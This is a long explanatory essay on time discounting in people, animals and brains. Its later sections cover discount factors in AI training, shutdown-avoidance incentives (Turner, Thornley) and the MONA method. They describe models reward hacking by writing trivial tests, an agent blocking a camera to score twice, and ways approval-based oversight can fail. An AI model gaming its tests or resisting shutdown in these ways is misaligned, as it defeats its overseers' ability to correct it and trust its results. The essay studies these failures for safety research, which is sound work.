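The raven's choice between food now and a tool for later could at best put a limit on its discount factor. To estimate the factor, experimenters offer a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, then vary an amount or a delay until the person or animal is indifferent. If utility is proportional to reward size, the smaller reward divided by the larger is the weight of the later date relative to the sooner one.

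*Assessing the utility of a novel cortical marker of delay discounting (C-DD)*, a study of early adolescents, uses a common version of the choice task. A computer offers $100 after a delay or less money now, and adjusts the smaller sum after each choice. Someone who turns down $50 now might next see $75 and, if she takes that, $62.50. Five such choices would narrow her indifference point, the immediate sum she values as much as the delayed $100, to a range of about $3. The researchers find this point at seven delays, from 6 hours to 5 years, and fit the curve 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k measures how steeply the weight on delayed money falls. A person who is indifferent between $50 now and $100 in a year has a k of 1 per year. The curve predicts that $100 in two years is worth $33 to her now, whereas exponential discounting would make it $25.

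### Three curves for one set of answers

Richard Thaler (1981) asked people what sum they would need in one month, one year or ten years to make waiting as good as getting $15 now. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reports median answers of $20, $50 and $100. Dividing $15 by these amounts gives weights of 0.75, 0.30 and 0.15 for the three dates. Exponential discounting would require all three weights to imply the same yearly discount factor, but they imply 0.03, 0.30 and 0.83.

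The table compares three curves, each fitted exactly to the one-year answer. The quasi-hyperbolic curve has a weight of 1 for now and βδᵗ for a delay of t years. It has a second parameter, so it can also match the ten-year answer.

| Delay | Median answer | Exponential (γ = 0.30) | Hyperbolic (k = 2.33) | Quasi-hyperbolic (β = 0.32, δ = 0.93) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $20 | $17 | $18 | $47 |
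| 1 year | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| 10 years | $100 | $2.5 million | $365 | $100 |

The exponential curve's prediction for ten years is far off. The hyperbolic curve's is much closer, though still more than three times too high. The quasi-hyperbolic curve is inaccurate at one month because it applies all the extra discounting immediately after the present, whereas in people's answers it is spread over the year. In 1992, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec proposed a more flexible hyperbola, also with two parameters. Fitted to the same two answers, it predicts about $25 for one month.

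Economists use the quasi-hyperbolic form mainly because it is easy to work with. If β is 0.7 and δ is 0.96 per year, the discount rate is 49% between this year and next, but only 4.2% between any two consecutive later years. According to Frederick and his co-authors, a model of this kind can explain why households approach retirement with large credit-card debts and a lot of wealth, little of it in cash.

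The exact shape of Thaler's curve deserves limited weight. *Exponential discounting anomalies* reports another set of his questions, in which the median answers were $30 for a delay of three months, $60 for one year and $100 for three years. So $100 was enough for a wait of three years in one set and ten years in the other, which suggests that people choose round numbers that look sensible beside their other answers.

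The implied discount rate also falls as the sum grows. People wanted $60 in a year in place of $15 now, $350 in place of $250, and $4,000 in place of $3,000. With continuous compounding, the implied yearly rates are 139%, 34% and 29%. The discount factor for a given date is the same for any amount of utility, so either utility isn't proportional to money or the answers reflect something besides discounting.

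None of the three objectives, in its simple form, produces Thaler's medians. No later sum would compensate a myopic agent for losing $15 now. If utility is proportional to money, an agent maximising the plain sum would ask for $15 at every date, and an exponential discounter would ask for sums that grow at a constant rate.

### Does impatience fall with delay?

The best-documented departure from exponential discounting is that people's discount rates fall as the delay grows. A hyperbola usually fits data on their choices better than an exponential curve does. People also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow.

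Frederick and his co-authors compared 42 studies and found that the estimated discount factor was higher in studies with longer delays. When they excluded studies with delays of a year or less, the correlation was almost zero (−0.0026). Impatience may therefore fall mostly within the first year.

People may look more patient about longer delays because they discount more when an interval is divided into parts. In 2001, Daniel Read asked people about a 24-month interval and about the three 8-month intervals within it. Discount rates were roughly equal across the three short intervals, so there was no sign that people became more patient about later dates. But people discounted more over the three short intervals combined than over the single long one. Suppose someone values a reward at 80% of its full worth for each 8-month delay, but at 60% for a 24-month delay. Compounding the three short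 delays gives 51%. No schedule of weights can produce both 51% and 60%, because the weight for the whole interval has to equal the product of the weights for its parts. This person would look like a hyperbolic discounter in an experiment that only measured delays from the present.

Some people even show the opposite pattern, with a yearly discount rate that rises as the delay gets longer. In 1999, Frederick asked 228 people to compare extra pleasant days at work this year with extra pleasant days later. On average, they valued 20 such days this year the same as 21 next year or 40 in five years. That is a discount rate of 5% a year over one year and 15% a year over five.

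### Pigeons and the slope test

James Mazur (1987) measured pigeons' indifference points by having them choose between two keys. A peck on the red key brought 2 seconds of access to grain after a fixed delay, such as 10 seconds. A peck on the green key brought 6 seconds of access after a delay that grew or shrank many times per session, depending on the bird's choices. The adjusting delay settled around the indifference point, where the bird chose both keys equally often. Mazur then repeated the procedure with other fixed delays.

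Plotting the adjusting delay against the fixed one separates the two forms of discounting. Let the smaller reward A₁ come after D₁ seconds and the larger reward A₂ after D₂. At indifference, the two forms imply

Exponential: D₂ = D₁ + log(A₂/A₁)/log(1/γ)

Hyperbolic: D₂ = (A₂/A₁) × D₁ + (A₂/A₁ − 1)/k

An exponential discounter will wait a fixed number of extra seconds for the larger reward, so the line has a slope of 1. For a hyperbolic discounter, the slope is the ratio of the rewards, here 3. If k is 1 per second, a pigeon that can get the small reward after 10 seconds will wait up to 32 seconds for the large one. If the small reward takes 20 seconds, the pigeon will wait up to 62 seconds for the large one.

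The pigeons' slopes were well above 1. In *Delay-amount tradeoffs in choices by pigeons and rats*, Mazur and Biondi varied the ratio of reward amounts by offering one food reward against two, one against three, and two against three. The slope changed with the ratio in both species, as it should if discounting is hyperbolic. In *Tradeoffs among delay, rate, and amount of reinforcement*, Mazur let pigeons choose between one delayed reward and a series of rewards at irregular intervals, and a hyperbola also described those results well.

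Pigeons reverse their preferences too. In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) gave six hungry birds 40 to 45 choices a day between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. Every trial lasted 60 seconds, so choosing the earlier reward didn't bring the next trial sooner. The birds tended to take the smaller reward when it was close and the larger one when both were further off.

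These results are hard to reconcile with a constant discount factor, but they may not show discounting at all. The hyperbola A/(1 + kD) equals 1/k times A/(1/k + D), so ranking rewards by it is the same as ranking them by food per second over the delay plus a fixed 1/k seconds. That is close to the rule Stephens and Anderson proposed for their jays, in which nothing after the next meal counts. Mazur's procedure can't distinguish a bird that discounts future food from one that follows such a rule.

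### What a measured rate measures

Across the 42 studies, annual discount rates range from −6% to infinity. Frederick and his co-authors point out that the range did not narrow as methods developed, unlike the range of estimates for a physical quantity such as the speed of light. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore estimated how workers discount future years of life from the extra pay they accept for dangerous jobs. One analysis gave 11%, and later analyses of the same data gave 2% and a range of 1% to 14%. Choices between cheap appliances and efficient ones implied rates of 17–20% for air conditioners, 138% for freezers and 243% for electric water heaters. The rate for water heaters may be so high because buyers don't know what one costs to run, rather than because they care less about next year.

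Money creates a more basic problem, because people don't have to spend it when they get it. Suppose someone with savings that earn 4% chooses $100 today over $150 in a year. She could have taken the $150, withdrawn $100 from her savings to spend today, and put $104 back a year later. She would then have the same $100 today and $46 more next year. So anyone who gives next year any weight should take the $150, however impatient she is. Choosing the $100 shows that she isn't thinking about her savings, so it doesn't reveal her discount factor.

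Other complications usually make people look more impatient than they are. A person may expect inflation, doubt that the money will arrive, or expect to be richer next year and need it less. Utility may also grow more slowly than money. If utility is the square root of the amount, someone who is indifferent between $100 now and $200 in a year discounts utility at 41% a year, although the dollar amounts imply a rate of 100%. Gretchen Chapman (1996) measured people's utility for money separately and found that they discounted utility at much lower rates than dollars.

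One much-cited experiment, by Uri Benzion and colleagues (1989), combined several of these problems. Participants, who had lived through three-digit inflation, imagined arriving to collect their earnings and learning that a "financially solid" institute was "temporarily short of funds". They then said what later sum would make up for the wait. Their answers implied discount rates from 9% to 60%. Frederick and his co-authors think it possible that no pure preference for earlier utility would remain after correcting for everything else.

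Other results don't fit any positive discount rate. Chapman (2000) asked people about sequences of headaches with the same total pain, lasting from an hour to twenty years. Between 82% and 92% preferred the pain to lessen over time, with the worst first. A discounter would put the worst last, a myopic agent would avoid the early pain, and an agent that maximised the plain sum would be indifferent. People also prefer rising wages to falling ones. They still did after Loewenstein and Nachum Sicherman explained that a salary falling from $27,000 to $23,000 would let them spend more in every year than one rising from $23,000 to $27,000. Anticipation and people's doubts about their own ability to save could each explain some of this.

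### Sixty-one countries

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, asked 13,629 people in 61 countries the same kinds of question. Participants first chose between about a tenth of their country's average monthly household income now and 10% more than that in a year, which for Americans meant $500 or $550. Those who refused to wait were then offered $600 in a year and, if they refused again, $750. Those who agreed to wait were offered $510 and then $505. Further questions concerned larger sums, payments and later dates.

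The researchers scored everyone from 0 (always patient) to 19 (always impatient). The average was 10.3, and country averages ran from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. Differences between countries accounted for no more than 20% of the variation in scores.

Fifty-four percent of participants showed at least one pattern of choices that a single discount rate can't explain. The most common, at 40%, was discounting gains more than losses. For example, someone might take $500 now over $550 in a year, which implies a rate above 10%, but also pay $500 now to avoid paying $550 in a year, which implies a rate below 10%.

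People in richer countries discounted somewhat less, and people in more unequal countries somewhat more. The inequality result needs checking, since the published estimate of 0.09 lies outside its own confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.06. A person's income relative to the national median did not predict their score. Discounting was much steeper where inflation was very high, as it should be if people think about what money will buy. A person who valued next year as much as this year but expected prices to rise by 60% would be right to refuse all three later offers.

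In the countries with the worst inflation, people steeply discounted future gains but not future payments. If falling purchasing power fully explained this, they would also have been keen to postpone payments. Doubt about whether a promised gain would arrive fits the pattern better.

All the choices were hypothetical. The team excluded nearly a quarter of its original respondents for failing an attention check, which asked whether they would rather have a sum now or the same sum in a year. Most of those excluded were presumably clicking at random, but the check would also have removed anyone who really wanted to wait, as Loewenstein's students did for the kiss.

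### Asking again, and paying in work

Ruggeri and his co-authors define present bias as being less patient about the first year than about the second. This pattern violates stationarity, but detecting a change of mind requires asking the same person again later. Yoram Halevy (2015) did this with real money, asking people again after some weeks. At least half were time-consistent, meaning that they kept to their plans, and about a quarter of those had violated stationarity. About half of the inconsistent people had stationary preferences on a given day. Callender notes that a substantial number of people violated invariance, meaning that their patience depended on the date.

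Hyperbolic discounting is therefore the wrong explanation for why many of these people change their minds. A person who needs cash for rent this month but didn't last month can discount exponentially on both occasions and still reverse a choice. Halevy's results are evidence against one fixed discount factor for such people, and equally against a fixed β.

In *Working over Time* (2015), Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger replaced money with tedious work, which a person can't put in the bank. Students divided tasks, such as transcribing blurry Greek letters, between two dates a week apart. Each task they took off the first date added tasks to the second at an exchange rate that varied, sometimes above one and sometimes below. They chose once in advance and again on the first date, when they assigned about 9% less work to that day than they had before. The fitted β was about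 0.9 for work, compared with about 0.97 for money in a companion study.

The students could also choose to bind themselves to their earlier decisions. About 59% did so when it was free, and those students had tended to be more present-biased, but hardly anyone would pay even a small amount for it. An agent with a constant discount factor, including a factor of 1, expects to agree with its plans later, so it has no reason to bind itself.

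Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch found a similar wish for commitment in 2002 among executives taking a course at MIT. They had to write three papers and could set their own deadlines, with a penalty of 1% for each day late. The executives could have made all three due at the end of the semester, yet many chose earlier dates. Few spaced their deadlines evenly, and the rest performed worse than executives whose deadlines were evenly spaced.

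Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer (2021) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that all had people divide a budget between dates. On average people were present-biased, and more so for things like work than for money. Researchers seem to have been somewhat more likely to report results showing present bias, and correcting for this narrowed the gap.

A β of 0.9 is close to exponential discounting and far from myopia, which would require a β of 0. It is also much higher than the β of 0.32 that fits Thaler's answers. Much of the extreme impatience people appear to show when asked about money therefore seems to come from the questions.

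### Soldiers who took the lump sum

People still look impatient when the stakes are large, however. When the United States reduced its armed forces in the early 1990s, it offered more than 60,000 people a choice between a lump sum on leaving and yearly payments. A sergeant with nine years of service could take $22,283 at once or $3,714 a year for 18 years, which adds up to three times as much. At the 7% interest rate of the time, the yearly payments were worth between $37,000 and $40,000, depending on whether the first one arrived immediately or after a year.

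John Warner and Saul Pleeter (2001) studied US military personnel who were offered a choice between a lump sum and an annuity for leaving the service in the early 1990s. Over half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. The two options were generally equal in value at a discount rate of 17.5%, or about 13% after inflation. The government saved $1.7 billion because so many people chose the lump sum.

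These were real choices about large sums from a payer that people had good reason to trust, so they are better evidence than a questionnaire. They still don't isolate a preference for earlier utility. Someone leaving the army may have had debts at 18%, or needed money to retrain or move house, and couldn't borrow against the yearly payments at 7%. Such a person might have taken the lump sum even if they gave all years equal weight. The choices of the minority who took the yearly payments are easier to interpret, because they gave up more than $18,000 immediately and no myopic agent would do that.

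### Discounting that comes from risk

A constant chance of survival acts as a discount factor, as it did for the growing asset. If a reward has probability h of disappearing at each step, its weight after t steps is (1 − h)ᵗ.

Peter Sozou showed in 1998 that the same reasoning can produce a hyperbola if the agent doesn't know the risk. Suppose the reward disappears at a constant rate λ, so that it survives until time t with probability e^(−λt). The agent thinks low values of λ more likely than high ones, with a density of (1/k)e^(−λ/k), which has a mean of k. Averaging the survival probability over all possible values of λ gives

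∫ e^(−λt) · (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k)/(t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

where the integral runs from 0 to infinity.

A simpler case shows why the discount rate falls. Suppose the daily risk of losing a reward is either 1% or 50%, with equal probability. The reward survives the first day with probability 0.745. If it does, the risk is probably 1%, so the reward's chance of surviving the second day rises to 0.826. The longer the reward lasts, the more likely it is that the risk is 1%.

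Sozou's formula matches the hyperbola that people use to explain preference reversals, but an agent that keeps learning about the risk doesn't reverse its preferences. In the earlier choice between 10 units on day 10 and 15 on day 11, with k = 1 per day, the agent plans on day 0 to wait, as the hyperbolic discounter did. If the rewards are still available on day 10, their survival has lowered the expected risk from 1 to 1/11 per day. The 15 units are then worth 15 × 11/12 = 13.75, so the agent still waits. This agent violates stationarity but keeps to its plans, like some of the people in Halevy's experiment. It would reverse its preference only if it were as ignorant of the risk on day 10 as it was on day 0, perhaps because it treated every immediate choice as a new situation.

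Risk alone probably doesn't explain the answers Thaler collected. To discount that much for risk alone, people with utility proportional to money would have had to believe there was a 25% chance of not getting the money after a month, and a 70% chance after a year. But the certainty of immediate rewards does affect people's choices. Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma (1995) found that 82% of people preferred 100 Dutch florins now to 110 in a month. When each option had only a 50% chance of paying, the share fell to 39%. Halving both chances would not change the preference of an agent that maximises discounted expected utility, whatever its discount factor. So people may prefer immediate rewards partly because they are certain.

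### Ultimate or instrumental?

The online argument about the three objectives was mainly about whether any discounting remains once such reasons are gone. The critic of the plain sum held that a rational agent may simply care less about later utility. His opponent thought discounting was mostly instrumental, meaning that it follows from an agent's circumstances and need not be one of its basic preferences. The agent may die before the reward arrives, be too old to enjoy it, or be unable to predict or affect the distant future. If those circumstances change, he thought, its discounting should change too.

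They disagreed on whether to choose 10 units of utility now or 11 in 20 years, all else equal. Anyone with a discount rate above about 0.5% a year would choose the 10 now.

It was hard even to state the case for a basic preference without appealing to circumstances. The critic argued that a decision-maker in 2007 should care 5% more about a family's clean water in 2008 than in 2009, partly because she would have another year to deal with 2009. Others replied that having more time to act is an instrumental reason, which would disappear if she had to decide about both years at once with no second chance.

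The critic's better argument was about burden of proof. He accepted that a life next year should matter as much today as a life in 101 years will matter a century from now. This principle, called invariance, doesn't imply that both lives should matter equally today, so he was right that his opponents needed a further premise to get a discount rate of zero. But he was wrong to think that invariance alone makes discounting exponential, because a hyperbolic discounter satisfies it too.

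They also disagreed about whether limited computation causes discounting. The opponent pointed to weak chess programs, which take material and miss sacrifices that would help them later because they examine only the next few moves. The critic answered that chess has no discounting by definition, since only the result counts. A program that can't search to the end of the game should estimate the result rather than ignore it. If people ignored results too distant to work out, nobody would go to school to earn more later. The critic was right to distinguish searching only a few moves ahead from having an objective that discounts later results.

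The critic granted that a constant chance of death works like a discount, but doubted that other kinds of uncertainty do. He offered a case he had not worked out. His go player now has a small stroke every six months, which turns 5% of his wins into losses, and an insight every year, which turns 10% of his losses into wins. Does this give the player a reason to discount?

Whether he should discount depends on what he is valuing. His share of wins settles at around a half, so later games are worth as much as earlier ones. But the benefit of a lesson he takes today fades. Each year, two strokes each multiply any advantage in his share of wins by 0.95, and an insight multiplies it by 0.9 because a better player has fewer losses left to convert. About 81% of the advantage remains after each year. He should therefore weight the benefits of lessons as if he had a yearly discount factor of about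 0.81, even though he gives every game full weight. The opponent was right that fading influence can look like discounting, and the critic was right that an uncertain future need not count for less.

For living things, the two positions are closer than they sound. The critic thought that evolution had often built discount factors into people, as it had their other moral instincts. The discount rate would then be instrumental for natural selection but basic for the person who has it. The opponent accepted that this was possible for animals, though he didn't notice such a preference in himself.

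A purely instrumental discounter should become patient when the risk goes away, while someone with a built-in rate should still discount. The effects of inflation and certainty show that circumstances account for a good part of measured discounting. No experiment has removed every instrumental reason to discount. The work experiment avoided the main problems with money and still found some extra weight on the present, but students can be uncertain about next week's workload too.

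### Immediate and delayed reward in the brain

The quasi-hyperbolic formula has an interpretation that attracted neuroscientists. Its total can be written as

(1 − β) × r₀ + β × (r₀ + δr₁ + δ²r₂ + …)

A myopic agent maximises the first term, and an exponential discounter maximises the expression in brackets. A person with a β of 0.9 therefore chooses as if giving 10% weight to the myopic agent's objective and 90% to the exponential discounter's.

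Samuel McClure and colleagues (2004) used brain scans to look for two such systems. People chose between a smaller gift certificate soon and a larger one later. Regions that respond to reward, including the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, were more active when one option was available the same day. Regions in the lateral prefrontal and parietal cortex were active regardless of the delays, and were relatively more active when people chose to wait. The researchers linked the first group of regions to β and the second to δ.

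People value immediate rewards more, so a region that tracks value in general would also respond more strongly to them. Joseph Kable and Paul Glimcher (2007) separated the two explanations by keeping the immediate reward at $20 and varying only the later one, at delays of up to six months. Activity in the ventral striatum, medial prefrontal cortex and posterior cingulate cortex rose and fell with the value of the later reward, as estimated from each person's choices. This activity dropped more steeply with delay in impatient people than in patient people.

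If those regions served a purely myopic agent, changes to a reward months away should not have affected them. Kable and Glimcher's results therefore count against a myopic system there, but not against β as a description of choices. The results are equally compatible with any objective that gives later reward some weight, because the researchers derived each person's discount curve from behaviour and then looked for it in the brain.

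Individual dopamine neurons respond when an animal's prospects turn out better than it expected, so a signal that predicts food makes them fire, and they fire less if the food will arrive later. Most models of this response gave all the neurons the same discount factor. Paul Masset and colleagues (2025) found that the factor varies between neurons in mice, with some neurons' responses dropping faster than others' as the delay increased. Neurons with a high factor in one task tended to have a high one in another.

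A mixture of exponential discounters with different factors doesn't discount exponentially. With two neurons whose factors are 0.5 and 0.9 per second, the average weight is 0.70 after one second, 0.53 after two and 0.43 after three. The ratio of each weight to the one before rises, because the neuron with the lower factor makes up less and less of the average. If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight after t seconds is 1/(1 + t). This is the same calculation as Sozou's, with neurons in place of possible risks.

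*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* simulated a learner built from many such parts and had it choose between two levers in a version of Mazur's procedure. The slope equalled the ratio of the rewards. An animal could therefore discount hyperbolically even if each part of its learning system discounts exponentially.

The animal could also compare its neurons' responses instead of averaging them. A neuron with a discount factor of 0.5 per second responds equally to 1 drop of juice after one second and 2 drops after two, since both are worth 0.5. For a neuron with a factor of 0.9, they are worth 0.9 and 1.62. From the two responses together, the animal could work out both how much juice is coming and when. In 2025, Margarida Sousa and colleagues reported that they could read a map of the sizes and times of expected rewards from the activity of dopamine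 neurons in mice.

Such a map is incompatible with the simplest version of the discounted sum, in which the brain stores a single value for each situation, calculated with one discount factor. But we can infer little from the map about the animal's objective. A hungry mouse could use it to choose the nearest food, and a well-fed one could use the same map to choose the largest, without learning anything new about either. The delays in these experiments were only seconds long, so the results can't show whether the same neurons help a person save for retirement.

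## Artificial agents trained for immediate or for long-run reward

A programmer who trains an artificial agent has to choose its discount factor. Developers currently use all three objectives: immediate reward, discounted reward and the plain sum of rewards. How a method is classified can depend on what counts as a step.

### Which objective developers use

Developers who train a chatbot on people's ratings usually treat each answer as a separate bandit problem with its own score, so the discount factor across answers is 0. But an answer is made of many tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. If each token is a step, the score arrives at the last step and usually counts in full towards every earlier token, so the same training maximises a plain sum over a finite episode.

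The choice is more explicit in reasoning models, which write out a long solution before they answer. Jingcheng Hu and colleagues (2025) trained one, Open-Reasoner-Zero, with a discount factor of exactly 1 and simple rules for rewarding answers. In a solution of 10,000 tokens, even a factor of 0.999 would leave the first token with less than 0.005% of the credit for a correct answer.

Programs that control robots or game characters may have no natural last step, and their developers usually discount future reward. Danijar Hafner and colleagues (2025) used a discount factor of 0.997 on more than 150 tasks in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, which gives an effective horizon of 333 steps.

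| Training | Episode | Discount factor within the episode | Weight on later episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated answers | one answer | 1 per token | 0 |
| Control tasks (Hafner) | one attempt at a task | 0.997 per step | 0 |
| Reasoning (Open-Reasoner-Zero) | one solution | 1 per token | 0 |

None of these methods rewards an agent for what happens after its episode. AI safety researchers therefore often call an agent myopic if it cares only about the current episode (e.g. *Non-myopia stories*, 2023). An agent that plans through a million steps is still myopic in this sense if the episode is that long. The stricter kind of myopia, with γ = 0, is the case of a one-step episode.

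### One agent with several discount functions

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, changed a simulated agent's discount function while keeping its task the same. The agent had an exact model of its environment. At each of 200 steps it could take a reward of 4, or move along a path that gave 1,000 after six moves in a row and nothing before that. Taking the smaller reward sent it back to the start of the path. Always taking the smaller reward earned 792 in total, and always following the path earned 33,000.

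With exponential discounting, the agent always took the small reward at discount factors up to 0.4 and always followed the path at 0.6 and above. At 0.5 it switched between the two, probably because its approximate search made errors. It never departed from the plan it had made one step earlier.

With hyperbolic discounting, the agent procrastinated endlessly in one setting. At every step it planned to take the reward of 4 once more and then set out for the reward of 1,000, but at the next step it made the same plan again. All 200 of its actions were therefore inconsistent with its previous plan, and it earned only 792.

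This can happen in principle, but not with the parameters in the paper. The weight of a reward d steps away is supposed to be 1/(1 + κd). Lamont and colleagues report procrastination at κ = 1.8, short-sighted choices below that and far-sighted ones above it, although a higher κ means steeper discounting. At κ = 1.8, setting out at once is worth 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 5) = 100, and taking the 4 first is worth 4 + 1,000/(1 + 1.8 × 6) = 88.7. An exact maximiser would set out at once at this and every other value of κ they tested, from 1 to 3.

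A smaller prize does make such an agent procrastinate. Suppose the path yields 120, κ is 1 and the agent looks seven steps ahead. Setting out at once and then taking one small reward of 4 is worth 120/6 + 4/7 = 20.6. Taking the small reward first and then setting out is worth 4 + 120/7 = 21.1, and taking the small reward at every step is worth 10.4. The agent therefore plans to delay by one step, but it faces the same choice at every step, so it never sets out.

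The simulation also included power discounting, with a weight of t^(−1.01) for the reward at step t. Because t counts from the agent's first step, not the present, the agent is time-consistent but grows more patient with age. At step 1, a reward five steps ahead has 16% of the weight of an immediate one, and at step 100 it has 95%. The simulated agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then mixed the two, and finally kept to the path. It earned 15,412 and never acted inconsistently. The formula implies that it should have followed the path from the start, since 16% of 1,000 is far more than 4. The simulations illustrate what each kind of discounting can do, but this mismatch shows that their thresholds and timings are unreliable.

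### Why safety researchers have wanted myopic agents

A myopic agent is indifferent to later reward, so it has no reason to build up resources, keep itself running for later steps, or hide its aims now in order to act on them later. *Open Problems with Myopia* gives the example of an agent that myopically imitates a person. The agent would never give that person a simple plan just because doing so would make them easier to imitate afterwards.

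Alex Turner and colleagues made part of this argument precise in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. A small example shows the effect of patience. Suppose an agent can either shut down permanently, or stay on for one step and then settle for ever in whichever of three other states has the highest reward. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1.

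Let s be the reward for being shut down, x the reward for the step in between, and m the highest of the other three. After multiplying all values by 1 − γ, shutting down is worth s and staying on is worth (1 − γ)x + γm. Since s is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it is lower than some number in that range equals the number. The averages of x and m are ½ and ¾, so staying on is better with probability

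½(1 − γ) + ¾γ = ½ + γ/4

A myopic agent thus stays on for half of all reward functions, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 for 72.5%, and an agent with a factor close to 1 for nearly 75%. If the last agent could choose among 99 states instead of three, its figure would approach 99%. Myopia removes the bias towards staying on, but a myopic agent will still resist shutdown if resisting brings immediate reward.

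The theorems assume a finite number of states, an agent that fully observes its state and acts optimally, and a way of counting reward functions that swaps rewards among states. Developers don't draw rewards at random, and training doesn't always produce optimal agents. In the example, a developer who gave the shutdown state the highest reward would get an agent that shuts down, however patient it is.

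Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to cause or prevent the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents whose preferences meet some innocuous-looking conditions will often interfere with the button even when they must give up something they value, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so.

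Suppose an agent gets 1 unit of reward at every step while it runs, and someone will press its shutdown button after this step unless the agent gives up some reward now to stop them. If the agent would otherwise run forever, staying on is worth as much to it as option B in the opening example, so it will give up nothing if it is myopic and as many as 9 units if γ is 0.9. A designer could try to compensate the agent for the shutdown with reward at the next step. At γ = 0.9, 10 units would make it indifferent, but with 12 it would give up as much as 1.8 units to have someone press the button.

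Making agents impatient reduces this problem but also makes them less competent. Thornley prefers to drop one of the usual conditions instead. He would train agents to have no preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that they could still have preferences about what happens within a life of any given length.

### MONA

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval), try to keep the safety of a myopic agent without its lack of foresight. Their method targets reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. It addresses only hacks that need several steps, such as disabling a sensor now to collect unearned reward later.

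In each state s, a MONA agent learns to pick the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

The formula's first term is the ordinary immediate reward, and its second is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The formula contains no later rewards, so the discount factor is 0.

Ordinary training develops foresight by passing later rewards back to earlier actions. It strengthens whatever led to a high total, whether or not anyone understands why it worked. In MONA, all foresight has to come from the overseer's forecast. In *MONA*, a companion post to the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the first kind "foresight-via-optimization" and the second "foresight-via-reward". A MONA agent has no reason to learn a strategy whose benefits the overseer can't see, even if the overseer doesn't recognise the strategy as harmful, because the agent gets no approval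 for the early steps and no credit for the later reward.

If approval equals the value a perfect planner could get from the next state, the agent acts optimally, as it would with potential-based shaping. If it equals the value an imperfect expert would get, the agent does at least as well as that expert, because it picks the best present action assuming the expert takes over afterwards. Reward shapers want the best possible forecast of future reward, while MONA's designers accept a worse one so that the agent won't find successful strategies that people can't understand.

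Farquhar and colleagues also prove that, in their causal model, an ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the current state, reward and approval. The MONA agent may still try to mislead the overseer about its current action.

### The test-writing experiment

In the main experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated each test from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness, but was not asked whether the tests covered the whole problem. The reward for code was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The reward for tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for code. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and trained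 ten models with each method. They told the models to act as bad programmers because Gemini was already too good at such problems to have much left to learn.

The models with ordinary training learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. They earned more measured reward than the MONA models but did worse on high-quality tests that neither group had seen. Both groups had the same reward function at each step and differed only in whether the reward for code also influenced how the model learned to write tests.

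Even a small weight on later reward can favour the hack, as an invented example shows. Suppose varied tests get a rating of 0.90 and lead to code that passes 60% of them, while trivial tests get 0.85 and lead to code that passes them all. With the rating weighted by 0.1 and the length penalty ignored, the totals are 0.09 + 0.6 = 0.69 for varied tests and 0.085 + 1 = 1.085 for trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. A myopic agent compares only 0.09 with 0.085, so it writes varied tests. The two options are equal at a discount factor of 0.0125, and any higher factor favours trivial tests.

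The outcome therefore depends on the small difference in ratings. In a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, David Lindner, who worked on MONA, said that the rater was probably biased towards more comprehensive tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. He thought this bias was probably the main reason the MONA models avoided trivial tests. The team did not try a rater that judged correctness alone. With such a rater, a myopic agent would have no reason to prefer either kind of test, and its choice would depend on habits from earlier training. Lindner said that a human overseer would also find ten near-identical tests odd, so the biased rater is more realistic.

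MONA can't prevent a hack that takes only one step. For example, some models wrote code that listed the expected output for each test, and the researchers relied on the length penalty to discourage this. In the other experiments, on loan applications and a small grid world, ordinary training also produced multi-step hacks that MONA avoided.

### How approval can fail

Approval must not depend on what actually happens after the action. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model finish the task and used the result as the approval, multi-step hacking returned. In the extreme case, an overseer who waited for the final reward and assigned it to each action would recreate ordinary training.

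Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that even a forecast can bring the problem back. In the interview, Filan illustrated the danger with a business plan that makes money through some hidden wrongdoing. An overseer who foresees neither the profit nor the wrongdoing has no reason to approve, and one who foresees both will refuse. An overseer who foresees only the profit will approve, and so train the agent to take the first step of the hack. Lindner thought a person who imagines how a plan would unfold was unlikely to foresee only the profit. He accepted that a prediction market could produce such a forecast, since traders could make money by predicting the result without judging how it came about.

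*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested approval from a learned model instead of an exact calculation. In this grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera with a box and then score twice. In data released with the original work, ordinary training led to hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, compared with 0% and 99.9% with MONA. Heath confirmed these figures from the released data without retraining the agents, so this is not an independent replication.

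His best run with learned approval also had no hacking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original. An agent that has barely learned the task may not have learned to hack yet, so we can't conclude much from this run about whether learned approval is safe.

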